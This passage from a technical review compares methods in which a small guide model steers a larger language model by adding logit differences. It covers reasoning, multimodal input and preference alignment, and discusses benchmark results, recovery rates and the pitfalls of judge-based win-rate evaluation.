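Across the six benchmarks, the 32B backbone averaged 822 tokens per answer on its own and 735 with RAST's 14B guide. This rules out longer answers as the source of RAST's gains, one of the alternative explanations that the previous section recommends testing.

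But running the 32B backbone with both 7B models means running 46 billion parameters for each token, and the result, 53.7, is only about the same as the tuned 14B model achieves by itself. RAST makes more sense for someone who already has to run the large model, perhaps for other tasks, and wants to improve its mathematics without training it.

Using several guides at once did not help. Ouyang and colleagues added the differences from the 1.5B, 7B and 14B models to the 32B backbone and got about 75.6 on MATH-500, compared with 80.7 for the 14B difference alone. They suspect that the three guides encode similar reasoning patterns. If so, adding all three at full weight would apply roughly the same change three times, and lower weights might have avoided the drop in score.

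### RAST on Llama and on programming

Ouyang and colleagues also added the difference from an 8B Llama guide to Llama-3.1-70B, the largest backbone in their paper.

| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-70B | With 8B guide |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 26.2 | 33.1 |
| AIME24 | 0.0 | 2.8 |
| AMC23 | 12.5 | 16.9 |
| Minerva | 10.3 | 12.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 5.9 | 7.1 |
| GSM8K | 56.1 | 82.2 |

All six scores rose, but GSM8K accounts for 60% of the total gain. The guide's training included problems from GSM8K and MATH, which Ouyang and colleagues say may explain the larger gains on those benchmarks. Some of the gain may also come from better formatting, since an untuned 70B model can probably solve many grade-school problems that it fails to finish or present properly. Neither PGR nor a recovery rate can be calculated, because the comparison lacks scores for the guide alone and for a tuned 70B model.

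The programming experiment used a 7B guide from Code-R1 and a 14B Qwen2.5 backbone, with greedy decoding for both systems. The average over three benchmarks rose from 62.1 to 66.5. The 3.1-point gain on HumanEval+ amounts to only five problems, but the gains on MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench amount to 26 and 29, which is better evidence that the method also works outside mathematics. Again, there is no comparison with the guide alone.

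### A 1.5B guide for a 32B model

ThinkLogit has a much larger size gap between its main guide, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and its backbone, the untuned Qwen2.5-32B. Zhang and colleagues sampled eight answers per question and compared the combination with two fully tuned 32B models: s1.1-32B, trained on 1,000 long solutions, and R1-Distill-32B, trained on 800,000.

| Benchmark | Guide | Backbone | Combination | s1.1-32B | R1-Distill-32B |
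|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.2 | 14.6 | 22.5 | 32.9 | 45.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 18.8 | 8.3 | 19.2 | 25.4 | 35.0 |
| AMC23 | 51.2 | 57.2 | 62.2 | 70.0 | 76.9 |
| MATH-500, hardest level | 47.5 | 44.7 | 55.3 | 72.2 | 72.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 28.9 | 36.9 | 41.8 | 51.9 | 55.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 36.2 | 48.3 | 54.1 | 58.0 | 75.4 |
| Average | 33.1 | 35.0 | 42.5 | 51.7 | 60.2 |

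On average, the combination scored 7.5 points above the backbone and 9.4 above the guide. It also scored 5 points above the 37.5 that would come from picking the better of the two models on each benchmark. This is a stronger result than RAST's narrow lead over its guides, but the combination is still far below the tuned models. It closes 45% of the gap between the backbone and s1.1-32B, and 30% of the gap between the backbone and R1-Distill-32B. ThinkLogit-DPO raised the average to 43.5.

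AIME 2025 is the exception. Adding the guide more than doubled the backbone's score there, but the combination beat the guide alone by only 0.4 points, or one answer out of 240.

The guide may also be better than its scores in the table. Zhang and colleagues stopped every answer at 8,192 tokens, and this guide's answers are often very long. It scored 16.2 on AIME 2024 in their tests, whereas Hochlehnert and colleagues got an average of 28.7 from the same model under other settings. The combination and R1-Distill-32B would probably score higher with a higher limit too. A rerun with a limit that few answers reach would show whether the combination still beats the guide on the AIME problems.

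Longer answers alone do not explain the gain. Zhang and colleagues also lengthened the backbone's answers without training it, either by replacing the token that ends an answer with "Wait" or by putting an example of a long solution in the prompt. Both methods were generally less accurate than ThinkLogit and sometimes less accurate than the backbone alone. Models forced to continue often just restated their conclusion. This comparison still lacks the majority-vote control from the previous section.

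One MATH-500 problem required finding the value of a cubic polynomial from conditions on its remainders. The guide answered 100 and the backbone 55. The combination started with a Python program, abandoned that approach as unworkable, and switched to algebra. It reached the correct answer, 15, after rechecking a substitution. Zhang and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the method, so it shows only that the combination can solve a problem that both models got wrong on their own.

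### Other ThinkLogit guides

Besides their main guide, Zhang and colleagues tested two 1.5B guides trained with reinforcement learning. The first, One-Shot-RLVR, learned from a single problem. The second, DeepScaleR, is more interesting because the backbone it guided, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, had already learned long reasoning.

| Guide and backbone | Benchmark | Guide | Backbone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
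| One-Shot-RLVR, Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | 13.3 | 14.6 | 17.5 |
| One-Shot-RLVR, Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2025 | 7.1 | 8.3 | 11.2 |
| DeepScaleR, R1-Distill-32B | AIME 2024 | 30.0 | 45.8 | 47.5 |
| DeepScaleR, R1-Distill-32B | AIME 2025 | 23.8 | 35.0 | 37.9 |

In the second test, the guide was 11 to 16 points worse than the backbone and still appeared to help. This case matters most for weak-to-strong generalisation, because if the guide were better than the backbone, a user would just run the guide. The four gains are consistent, which is encouraging, but each is four to seven more correct answers out of 240, which is too few to be convincing alone.

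A larger guide helped much more. With R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the guide, the original 32B backbone scored 35.8 on AIME 2024, compared with 22.5 with the 1.5B guide. On AMC23, it scored 69.9, compared with 62.2. Zhang and colleagues do not report what the 7B guide scored alone. If it scored more than 35.8 on AIME 2024, running the guide by itself would work better on that benchmark than the combination.

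### UniR on larger backbones

A RAST or ThinkLogit guide learns without a backbone, whereas a UniR module learns by correcting one particular model. Kim and colleagues tested whether UniR modules still helped when attached to larger models from the same family. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks with greedy decoding.

| Module | Backbone | Backbone alone | With module | Gain |
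|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B (used in training) | 35.6 | 43.9 | 8.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 14B | 51.1 | 53.6 | 2.5 |
| Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 14B | 51.1 | 52.8 | 1.7 |
| Llama 1B | Llama 3B (used in training) | 26.1 | 36.0 | 9.9 |
| Llama 1B | Llama 8B | 33.7 | 35.5 | 1.8 |

The Qwen module kept about 30% of its gain on the larger backbone, and the Llama module kept about 18%. The gains probably shrank because the modules had adapted to the models they trained with. The theory predicts this, because the right additions to the logits depend on how a particular backbone would continue. Larger models may also have fewer mistakes to correct, but this is a less likely explanation. The 8B Llama backbone got about as many problems wrong as the 3B Qwen backbone, yet it gained 1.8 points, compared with 8.3 for the Qwen backbone.

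The transferred gains are also less certain than they look. AIME24 has only 30 problems but counts for a fifth of the average, so one problem changes the average by 0.67 points. The whole gain on the Llama backbone equals fewer than three AIME problems, and the 1.5B module's lead over the 0.5B module on the 14B backbone equals about one. Kim and colleagues report improvement on most benchmarks, so AIME24 is unlikely to account for all of the gains, but several sampled runs would give a much better estimate.

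Weak-to-strong generalisation in the basic sense is clear on the training backbone. With sampling, the trained 1.5B module averaged 33.1 alone and the 3B backbone 33.7, while together they averaged 42.7. The module is so much weaker than the 14B backbone that even a small gain there is notable. Both the paper and the conference slides by Kim and colleagues compare the 14B combination only with the untuned backbone, so the share of the possible improvement that it achieves is unknown.

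A result at 7B suggests that training a new module may be worthwhile. Kim and colleagues trained a 1.5B module with a 7B backbone, and the combination averaged 49.7, slightly more than the 48.9 from training the whole 7B model. If a module trained with the 14B backbone scored much higher than 53.6, the gap would show how much performance is lost by transferring a module instead.

Kim and colleagues also compared UniR with RAST on their 3B backbone, using 1.5B models to guide it. UniR averaged 42.7 and RAST 36.3, but UniR had an advantage because its module had been trained with that backbone and the RAST guide had not. It is unclear which works better on larger backbones. In separate experiments with 1.5B guidance and 14B Qwen backbones, RAST gained 3.8 points and UniR 2.5, but the benchmarks, prompts and starting models differed. Testing both on the same 14B model would show which kind of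 module transfers better.

### Backbones that take images and sound

A text-only module can also steer a model that takes images, as long as the two share a vocabulary. Kim and colleagues attached a 0.5B module, trained only on the text problems in GSM8K, to a 3B vision-language model. The module improved the model's scores on two sets of math questions with diagrams. It never receives the diagram, so it relies on the question and whatever the backbone has already written about the diagram. Some of the gain could come from formatting, because the module's training rewarded only answers inside the required tags.

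Guan, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkOmni*, apply a similar idea to models that accept images, audio and video. Such models often have no separate guide pair for reasoning. ThinkOmni therefore uses a text-only reasoning model as the guide and subtracts the backbone's own logits when it receives only the text:

$$z_{\text{backbone, all inputs}}+\alpha\,(z_{\text{guide, text}}-z_{\text{backbone, text}})$$

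The guide and the backbone are separate models, so this difference includes knowledge and phrasing as well as reasoning skill. Weighting it too heavily can produce output that doesn't reflect the image or sound.

ThinkOmni adjusts the guide's weight at every token. It measures how far the guide's distribution is from the backbone's text-only distribution, then how far adding the image or sound moves the backbone's distribution from that text-only one. The guide's weight is the first distance minus the second, limited to between 0 and 1. If the distances are 0.5 and 0.1, the weight is 0.4. The remaining 0.6 goes to a second term, which amplifies the effect of the image or sound on the backbone. The output should therefore depend mostly on the backbone when the model reads a label from a picture, and mostly on the guide when it does the algebra that follows.

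A 7B Qwen2.5-Omni backbone improved on all six benchmarks with Qwen3-8B as the guide, and its average rose from 50.6 to 54.5. The largest gain was 7.9 points on MathVision, a set of visual mathematics problems. With a 7B DeepSeek guide, the average rose to 52.6. The second term alone, without a reasoning guide, accounts for little of the gain on mathematics. But on OmniBench, a more general test, it raised the backbone's score from 42.1 to 43.1, and ThinkOmni with the DeepSeek guide scored 43.2, so the reasoning guide added almost nothing there.

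These guides are as large as the backbone or larger. When Guan and colleagues tested guides of different sizes, the smallest lowered scores on OmniBench and on MathVista, another visual mathematics test. ThinkOmni is therefore good evidence that reasoning can transfer from text to other kinds of input, but not that a small model can improve a much larger one.

Better reasoning can lead a model to reject something it has already read correctly from an image. In one failure, the combination was given a photograph of a beaker with a highest marking of 400 ml and a label that reads 600 ml. It read the marking correctly, then reasoned that part of the beaker must be out of view and gave the wrong answer.

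*ProxyThinker* (2025) is closer to the weak-to-strong case. It steers a 32B vision-language model with the logit difference from a 7B visual reasoner, so both models take the image as input. With an efficient implementation, the combination scored 41.4 on a subset of MathVision in 578 seconds, compared with 19,133 seconds for the implementation that earlier methods used. In one example, the large model makes a commonsense mistake and the small one reasons only superficially, but together they reach the right answer.

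### Passing on reasoning as text

A small model can also transfer reasoning to a large one through text instead of logits, by writing part of the reasoning for the large model to continue. This works even if the models have different vocabularies, and it does not require access to the large model's probabilities.

In *Allspark*, Liang, Wang and Liang (2026) train a small model to take turns writing segments of reasoning with a frozen copy of itself, and the frozen copy gives the final answer. They then replace the copy with a stronger model, without further training. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, this improved accuracy within the Inkling family and with Kimi and Nemotron models, although the benefit varied with the inference settings.

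*PreciseCoder* (2026) tests a 9B model trained to repair programs with small, precise edits. In one experiment, its base model received the trained model's reasoning and wrote the repair without thinking further. It gained 73% of training's improvement in correctness and 60% of its improvement in precision. The average edit shrank from 13.7 lines to 6.5. The same reasoning also led larger and stronger models to edit more precisely.

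These results suggest another control for logit modules, in which the backbone reads the guide's reasoning and then answers, using about the same compute as combining their logits. If this works equally well, there is little reason to add logits at every token. But when the guide makes an early mistake, the backbone in this control receives the whole flawed argument, whereas adding logits lets it influence each step.

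### Drawing out ability or adding it

A module might improve a backbone by drawing out ability the backbone already has, for example by making it check its work, or by supplying steps the backbone would almost never find. Both Ouyang et al. and Kim et al. lean towards the first view. Kim et al. list as a limitation that the backbone's latent abilities bound UniR's performance. Adding scores doesn't itself impose this bound, because a module with large enough scores could determine the whole answer. Experiments are needed to establish whether small modules do this in practice.

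ThinkLogit's science results are among the best evidence that the guide draws out ability the backbone already has. GPQA Diamond has PhD-level questions with four possible answers. The guide scored 28.9, barely better than guessing, yet adding its logit difference raised the backbone's score from 36.9 to 41.8. With so little scientific knowledge to contribute, the guide probably helped by changing how the backbone used its own. The One-Shot-RLVR results are weaker evidence for the same explanation. Their guide was trained on a single problem, which can hardly have taught it much mathematics.

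Transfer between languages gives similar evidence. A UniR module trained only on English mathematics problems raised accuracy on problems in Japanese from 42.0 to 50.4 and in Spanish from 62.4 to 66.8. The module cannot have learned Japanese mathematical phrasing from this training, but it could have learned when to finish and how to format an answer.

The geometry failure described earlier also fits this view. Neither model produced the idea that a family of line segments all touch a single curve. Longer reasoning cannot help much when neither model is likely to produce the missing insight.

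The main evidence that the module adds skill is that larger guides produce larger gains. RAST improved the 32B backbone by 4.1 points with the 1.5B guide, 8.4 with the 7B guide and 10.9 with the 14B guide. If the module only made the backbone reason more carefully, even a small guide might be enough. Zhang and colleagues also argue, based on their own 7B guide, that ThinkLogit transfers specific reasoning abilities as well as a style. But a larger guide may just be better at prompting the backbone to check a step or change approach at the right time, and the backbone would still rely on its own ability to carry out the work.

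On AIME 2025, ThinkLogit solved more problems in four attempts than the backbone did in 16. On AMC23, MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, RAST sometimes found correct answers to more problems than the untuned backbone did with the same number of attempts, and it matched or beat the tuned 32B model on all six benchmarks. But when Ouyang and colleagues used majority votes instead, RAST clearly trailed the tuned model on AIME24 and AMC23, so it could find right answers there but not produce them reliably.

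Neither result proves that a module added new ability. If a backbone solves a problem 1% of the time, 16 attempts have only a 15% chance of including a success, and reaching 95% takes about 300 attempts. The extra solutions could also come directly from the guide, which in ThinkLogit was more than twice as accurate as the backbone on AIME 2025.

A better test would extend the last step of the earlier protocol by sampling the backbone as well as the guide several hundred times on each problem. Gains on problems that the backbone sometimes solves and the guide never does would show that the guide had drawn out an ability the backbone already had. Gains on problems that only the guide solves would show that it had supplied something the backbone lacked. Gains on problems that neither model ever solves would be the most interesting, because they would mean that the combination could do something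 neither model could do alone.

The evidence so far suggests that small guides mainly draw out reasoning ability the backbone already has, though a strong guide probably adds some skill too. A small module should therefore help most when the backbone knows the subject but has not learned to reason at length, and least when it already reasons well or lacks the necessary knowledge.

### Sizes and generations still untested

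The largest backbones in these experiments have 70 billion parameters. At that size, RAST was tested on six mathematics benchmarks and ThinkLogit on one, and neither was compared with a tuned 70B model. UniR's largest backbone has 14 billion parameters. The fall in recovery with RAST and the smaller gains with UniR suggest that a fixed module will help even larger models less, but there are too few data points to tell whether the benefit levels off or disappears.

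These papers also do not test mixture-of-experts backbones, which use only part of their network for each token. Many of the largest open-weight models have this design. Such a backbone does less computation per token than a dense model of the same total size, so a module would add proportionally more to its running time.

The age of the backbones probably limits the evidence more than their size does. Almost all are Qwen2.5, Llama 3, OLMo 2 or EXAONE 3.5 models from 2024 or early 2025, and most had no training in long reasoning, which newer models often already have. The closest test of adding a module to a model with such training is *ThinkLogit*'s experiment with R1-Distill-32B, where the guide added 1.7 and 2.9 points on two small benchmarks. *ThinkOmni* used a newer Qwen3 guide, but only with Qwen2.5-based backbones, and the Kimi and Nemotron results in *Allspark* came from exchanging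 text rather than adding logits.

The tests also capped answer length, at 16,384 tokens for RAST, 8,192 for ThinkLogit and 2,048 for UniR's mathematics tests. Current reasoning models can write much more on a hard problem, which gives small steering errors more time to build up.

A useful next experiment would attach the same small guide to several sizes of a recent reasoning model, with a tuned version of each size as the upper bound. Keeping the guide fixed would show how the benefit changes with the backbone alone. Reporting the guide's own score at every token limit would also show whether the larger model improves because of the guide or is only catching up with it.

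## Moving preferences and instruction-following to larger models

Most tests of whether helpfulness, politeness and similar qualities transfer to larger models use another model as the judge. A 7B guide can clearly turn an untuned 70B model into a usable assistant, but it is harder to establish how much better that assistant is than the guide alone.

### Separating pretraining from tuning

Developers usually pretrain a chat model on a huge amount of general text, then tune it on a much smaller set of examples or human preferences. Mitchell and colleagues wanted to know which abilities improve when only one of these stages is done at a larger scale. Their method, emulated fine-tuning, adds the logit difference from one model to an untuned model of a different size. Up-scaling adds a small model's difference to a large model, and down-scaling does the reverse. Down-scaling saves no compute,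 but it shows what tuning at a larger scale contributes.

Mitchell and colleagues tested Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon models, pairing 7B models with models of up to 180B. The prompts were 256 everyday requests and 256 questions about science, history and daily life. GPT-4 judged helpfulness by estimating the chance that an extremely critical user would be completely satisfied, and factuality by counting the errors in each answer. They set the small tuned model's score to 0 and the large tuned model's to 1, so their results are PGRs.

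On average, up-scaling closed nearly 70% of the gap in factuality but less of the gap in helpfulness. Down-scaling tended to do more for helpfulness. The researchers conclude that larger-scale pretraining mainly adds knowledge, while larger-scale tuning mainly makes answers more satisfying.

One example is a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model answers with a place, but not reliably the right one. The large untuned model has the facts right but may give his year of birth instead. Adding the difference between the small tuned and untuned models rules out the year and leaves the large model's choice of place. Similarly, in an answer about the calories in cauliflower, the combination differed sharply from the small tuned model at only two points, one of them the number of calories.

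The factuality scores depend on a noisy judge. GPT-4 found errors in about half of 100 answers, and crowdworkers agreed with it on whether an answer contained any error only 61% of the time. Mitchell and colleagues rechecked 30 of the disagreements and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them. This suggests that GPT-4 was the better judge, but it doesn't show how often both were wrong.

They also tuned one 7B model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then mixed the two logit differences in varying proportions. The mixture gave a better trade-off between the two qualities on a 70B backbone than on a 7B one. Adding logit differences can also carry over behaviour that developers have tried to remove.

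### Proxy-tuning Llama 2

Liu and colleagues tested the up-scaling formula on standard benchmarks, with the 7B Llama 2 chat model as the guide and the untuned 13B and 70B models as backbones. The 13B and 70B chat models served as the ceilings. The recovery rates and PGRs below are calculated from their scores.

| Benchmark | Backbone size | Backbone | Guide | Combination | Tuned backbone | Recovery rate | PGR |
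|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm (win rate) | 13B | 2.1 | 82.5 | 83.4 | 87.3 | 95% | 19% |
| AlpacaFarm (win rate) | 70B | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% | 70% |
| GSM8K | 13B | 6.6 | 23.0 | 26.4 | 32.4 | 77% | 36% |
| GSM8K | 70B | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% | 31% |
| ToxiGen (% toxic) | 13B | 70.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 100% | – |
| ToxiGen (% toxic) | 70B | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% | – |
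| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 13B | 38.6 | 55.9 | 57.4 | 61.6 | 82% | 26% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 70B | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65% | 27% |
| TruthfulQA, written answers | 13B | 49.1 | 81.3 | 82.0 | 80.4 | 105% | – |
| TruthfulQA, written answers | 70B | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121% | – |

AlpacaFarm has 805 open-ended instructions, and GPT-4 compares each answer with one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. ToxiGen contains hateful statements that a model should refuse to continue. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and a written answer counts only if it is both true and informative. There is no PGR where the guide already matches or beats the tuned backbone.

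Liu and colleagues report that proxy-tuning closed 91% of the gap at 13B and 88% at 70B, averaged over the five tests. These figures are high mainly because the untuned backbones barely follow instructions. By the same measure, the 7B chat model alone would close 87% of the gap at 13B and 76% at 70B. The larger backbone therefore adds about 5 points at 13B and 11 at 70B.

On TruthfulQA, the 70B combination wrote true answers 92.3% of the time, compared with 85.8% for the tuned 70B model. Liu and colleagues suggest that steering may preserve knowledge that direct tuning damages. But the combination scored 9 points lower than the tuned model at picking the true answer from a list, so its written answers may just be more cautious. The results at different guidance weights also support this explanation, since truthfulness kept rising up to a weight of 2, the highest they tried, while informativeness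 peaked at 0.4.

They also tried guides with more specialised training. For programming, the guide was a 7B Code Llama model, further trained on a large amount of code. For trivia and grade-school mathematics, they tuned a 7B model on each benchmark's training questions.

| Benchmark | Backbone size | Backbone | Guide | Combination | Tuned backbone | Recovery rate | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
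| CodexEval (programming) | 13B | 33.7 | 68.9 | 65.7 | 78.6 | 71% | −33% |
| CodexEval (programming) | 70B | 62.0 | 68.9 | 70.7 | 89.2 | 32% | 9% |
| DS-1000 (programming) | 13B | 26.2 | 53.6 | 42.8 | 56.9 | 54% | −327% |
| DS-1000 (programming) | 70B | 43.9 | 53.6 | 50.6 | 67.6 | 28% | −21% |
| TriviaQA | 13B | 36.8 | 55.8 | 55.9 | 59.5 | 84% | 3% |
| TriviaQA | 70B | 45.2 | 55.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 | 98% | 95% |
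| GSM8K | 13B | 6.6 | 40.6 | 43.9 | 51.0 | 84% | 32% |
| GSM8K | 70B | 9.6 | 40.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 | 76% | 49% |

The best result is on TriviaQA with the 70B backbone. The benchmark requires a short answer that exactly matches an accepted one. The large model probably knew many of the answers already, so the guide only had to supply the format. In programming, by contrast, the combination was worse than the guide alone in three of the four tests. Liu and colleagues suggest that general pretraining at a larger scale adds little once the small model has specialised in a domain. The PGR of −327% is so extreme only because the gap between the guide and the tuned backbone is 3.3 points.

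### Which tokens changed

Liu and colleagues compared the 13B backbone's token probabilities with and without the chat guide. On TruthfulQA, the words whose probability rose most included "common", usually in "is a common myth", and "provide", usually in "I cannot provide". On GSM8K, guidance raised the probability of the chosen token by 0.131 on the left-hand side of equations, where the model sets up a calculation, and by 0.056 on the right-hand side, where it gives the result. They conclude that guidance affects reasoning and style more than facts. The TruthfulQA words support the point about style, but the equations are weaker evidence. The left-hand side largely determines the right, so the backbone may already have given the result a high probability without guidance.

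Guidance changed the backbone's top choice at 13.5% of tokens on GSM8K and 24.6% on ToxiGen. Most of these changes came early in the answer, but guiding only the first few tokens had limited effect because the backbone tended to fall back into endless repetition. In the RAST experiments, an untuned model's top choice differed from the text of a reasoning-trained model at fewer than 5% of tokens. Chat tuning may therefore alter more of an answer than reinforcement learning for mathematics does, although the two experiments used different models and texts.

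### Preference modules on Tulu 2

Xu and colleagues tested GenARM, which trains its module on ranked pairs of answers, with Tulu 2 models of 7B, 13B and 70B. At each size, the backbone was a model tuned on example answers, and the ceiling was that model tuned further with DPO. They trained one 7B module on UltraFeedback, the ranked answers also used to train the DPO models, and attached it to all three backbones.

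They compared it with two methods that use an ordinary 7B reward model. ARGS scores partial answers, and best-of-16 generates 16 complete answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. For each of the 805 prompts in AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 compared each system's answer with the 7B backbone's answer.

GenARM beat both methods at every size. ARGS produced gibberish at a guidance weight of 1.5, so Xu and colleagues lowered the weight to 0.4, the highest they found that avoided the problem. Compared with DPO, GenARM was better at 7B and nearly as good at 13B, and it recovered more than 70% of the gap at 70B. The share of the gap recovered therefore falls as the backbone grows, as it did with RAST. In direct comparisons, GenARM beat the DPO models at 7B and 13B and lost narrowly at 70B.

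Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026) object in *LLMdoctor* that a module trained on whole answers has to spread each preference over every token, including neutral words such as "and". To find the tokens that matter, their method scores each answer with the same model under two prompts, one asking for thorough answers and the other for lazy ones. Tokens whose log-probability differs sharply between the prompts get a positive reward in preferred answers and a negative one in rejected answers. Other tokens get no reward. A small "doctor" model learns from these rewards, and the method adds its log-probabilities to the backbone's.

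With a 7B doctor, the 70B Tulu 2 backbone won 82.5% of comparisons after a correction for answer length, and the 70B DPO model won 82.0%. The difference is about four prompts out of 805, so the two are tied. Even a tie would be a good result for a doctor that learned from a 7B model's token scores and never trained with the 70B backbone.

However, the opponent in every comparison was the 7B Tulu 2 model without preference tuning. A 70B model from the same family should often beat it without guidance, so the doctor's contribution is the difference between 82.5% and the unguided 70B model's win rate. That difference would be 12.5 points if the unguided model won 70% of the time, but only 4.5 if it won 78%.

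Shen and colleagues also argue that earlier modules limit the backbone to the small model's ability. They prove that as the guidance weight grows without limit, the combination chooses only the tokens that the module ranks highest. The proof is correct, but it also applies to their own method, which adds log-probabilities in the same way. It also has little bearing on ordinary weights. At a weight of 1, the proxy-tuned 70B model beat the small model guiding it by 13 points on GSM8K.

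### Guides much smaller than 7B

Most evidence for smaller guides comes from weak-to-strong search rather than logit addition. Zhou and colleagues used a pair of 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models to steer Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on two narrow tasks, writing text with a chosen sentiment and summarising. The search worked at least as well as existing methods.

*W2S-AlignTree* (2025) extends this to a tree search that can return to earlier branches, and tests it on general instructions with a 1B Llama 3.2 pair. A reward model scored the answers (higher is better), and the 1B guide alone scored 0.64.

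| Backbone | Alone | With 1B guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, untuned | −0.75 | −0.50 |
| Llama 2 7B, chat | 0.79 | 1.01 |
| Llama 3 8B, untuned | −0.68 | −0.10 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, untuned | 0.90 | 1.33 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 1.45 | 1.51 |

The tuned Llama models and both Qwen models were already better than the guide and still improved, which is weak-to-strong generalisation. The untuned Llama models also improved but stayed far below the guide, so running the 1B guide alone would have been better. These backbones may rarely have written a good reply for the search to select. Adding logits can make good replies much more likely, as the jump from 2% to 83% on AlpacaFarm shows. In the closest test of logit addition with a guide this small, the byte-level experiment described earlier, a 1B guide and an 8B backbone together only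 tied with the guide alone on AlpacaEval 2.

### What win rates can show

A recovery rate based on win rates depends on which model's answers are used for comparison. When Xu and colleagues compared the same answers with GPT-4's instead of the 7B model's, GenARM's recovery at 70B fell from more than 70% to just over 60% with the length correction and 50% without it.

A simple model shows why this can happen. Suppose each system has a strength, and its odds of winning are *e* to the power of its strength minus the opponent's. Let the backbone, combination and tuned model have strengths of 1, 2 and 3, so that the combination is halfway between the other two. Against an opponent of strength 0, they win 73%, 88% and 95% of the time, so the recovery rate is 68%. Against an opponent of strength 4, they win 5%, 12% and 27% of the time, so the recovery rate is 32%. A weak opponent makes the combination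 look closer to the tuned model because both win nearly every time.

Another problem is that model judges tend to prefer longer answers. AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate corrects for this with a regression that predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length. The regression is then used to estimate how often the model would win if both answers were equally long. In *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (2025), most tuning methods raised the raw win rate, but many lowered the length-controlled one. The best method scored about 36% on the raw measure and 17% on the corrected one. The AlpacaFarm scores for proxy-tuning are raw, so longer answers may account for part of them.

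Correcting for length can also mislead. Against GPT-4, best-of-16 had a higher length-controlled win rate than GenARM and even the 70B DPO model. Xu and colleagues attribute this to best-of-16's answers being much shorter than GPT-4's. In direct comparisons, however, GenARM beat best-of-16 at every model size on both measures.

Good evidence supports using the judge to rank models. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that AlpacaEval's developers checked it against 20,000 human annotations, and that its length-controlled scores correlated at 0.98 with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. But a high correlation across many different models does not show that the judge can distinguish between two ways of steering the same backbone. The judge and the training data may also reflect the same preferences. UltraFeedback's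 rankings came from GPT-4, so a module trained on them may learn GPT-4's preferences as well as people's.

Published error ranges can be too narrow as well. Shen and colleagues report that their method won 57.8% (± 0.33 points) of comparisons with a DPO model on 300 prompts. The sampling error from 300 prompts is nearly 3 points, so the reported range cannot include it.

A better opponent would make the results easier to interpret. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) compares each tuned model with its own untuned version, and instructs the judge not to prefer an answer just for being longer. For a logit module, the equivalent opponent is the unguided backbone. A win rate of 50%, counting ties as half, would mean the module had no overall effect. A second comparison, with the tuned backbone, would show how far the module falls short of tuning.

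### Whether preferences transfer more fully than reasoning

Recovery rates suggest that preferences and instruction-following transfer more fully than math reasoning. With the same 7B chat guide and 70B backbone, proxy-tuning recovered 97% of the gap between the untuned and directly tuned 70B models on AlpacaFarm and all of it on ToxiGen, but only 53% on GSM8K. This is a better comparison than GenARM against RAST or ThinkLogit, because those methods were tested on different models, and GenARM's results are win rates while the other two report accuracy.

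PGR is less consistent. At 70B it was 70% on AlpacaFarm and 31% on GSM8K, but at 13B it was lower on AlpacaFarm (19%) than on GSM8K (36%). The 13B AlpacaFarm figure reflects a gain of only 0.9 points, or about seven prompts, so neither ordering is reliable. The emulated fine-tuning results also don't fit a simple rule, since the small guide left a larger share of the helpfulness gap unclosed than of the factuality gap.

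A more likely explanation for the high recovery rates is that small models learn to behave like chat assistants almost as well as large ones do. The 7B chat model already scored 82.5 on AlpacaFarm, against 90.4 for the 70B chat model, and wrote no toxic answers on ToxiGen. Its logit difference could therefore close most of the gap even if the larger backbone added little. On GSM8K, the 7B chat model scored less than half as high as the 70B chat model, so much more depended on how well the backbone could use the logit difference.

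This makes a small guide a reasonable way to give a large untuned model a format, a tone or a tendency to refuse, but a less reliable way to match the depth and judgement of a large tuned assistant. A fair test would use the same guide and backbone for both kinds of task, and compare the guide, the unguided backbone and the tuned backbone with the same baseline.
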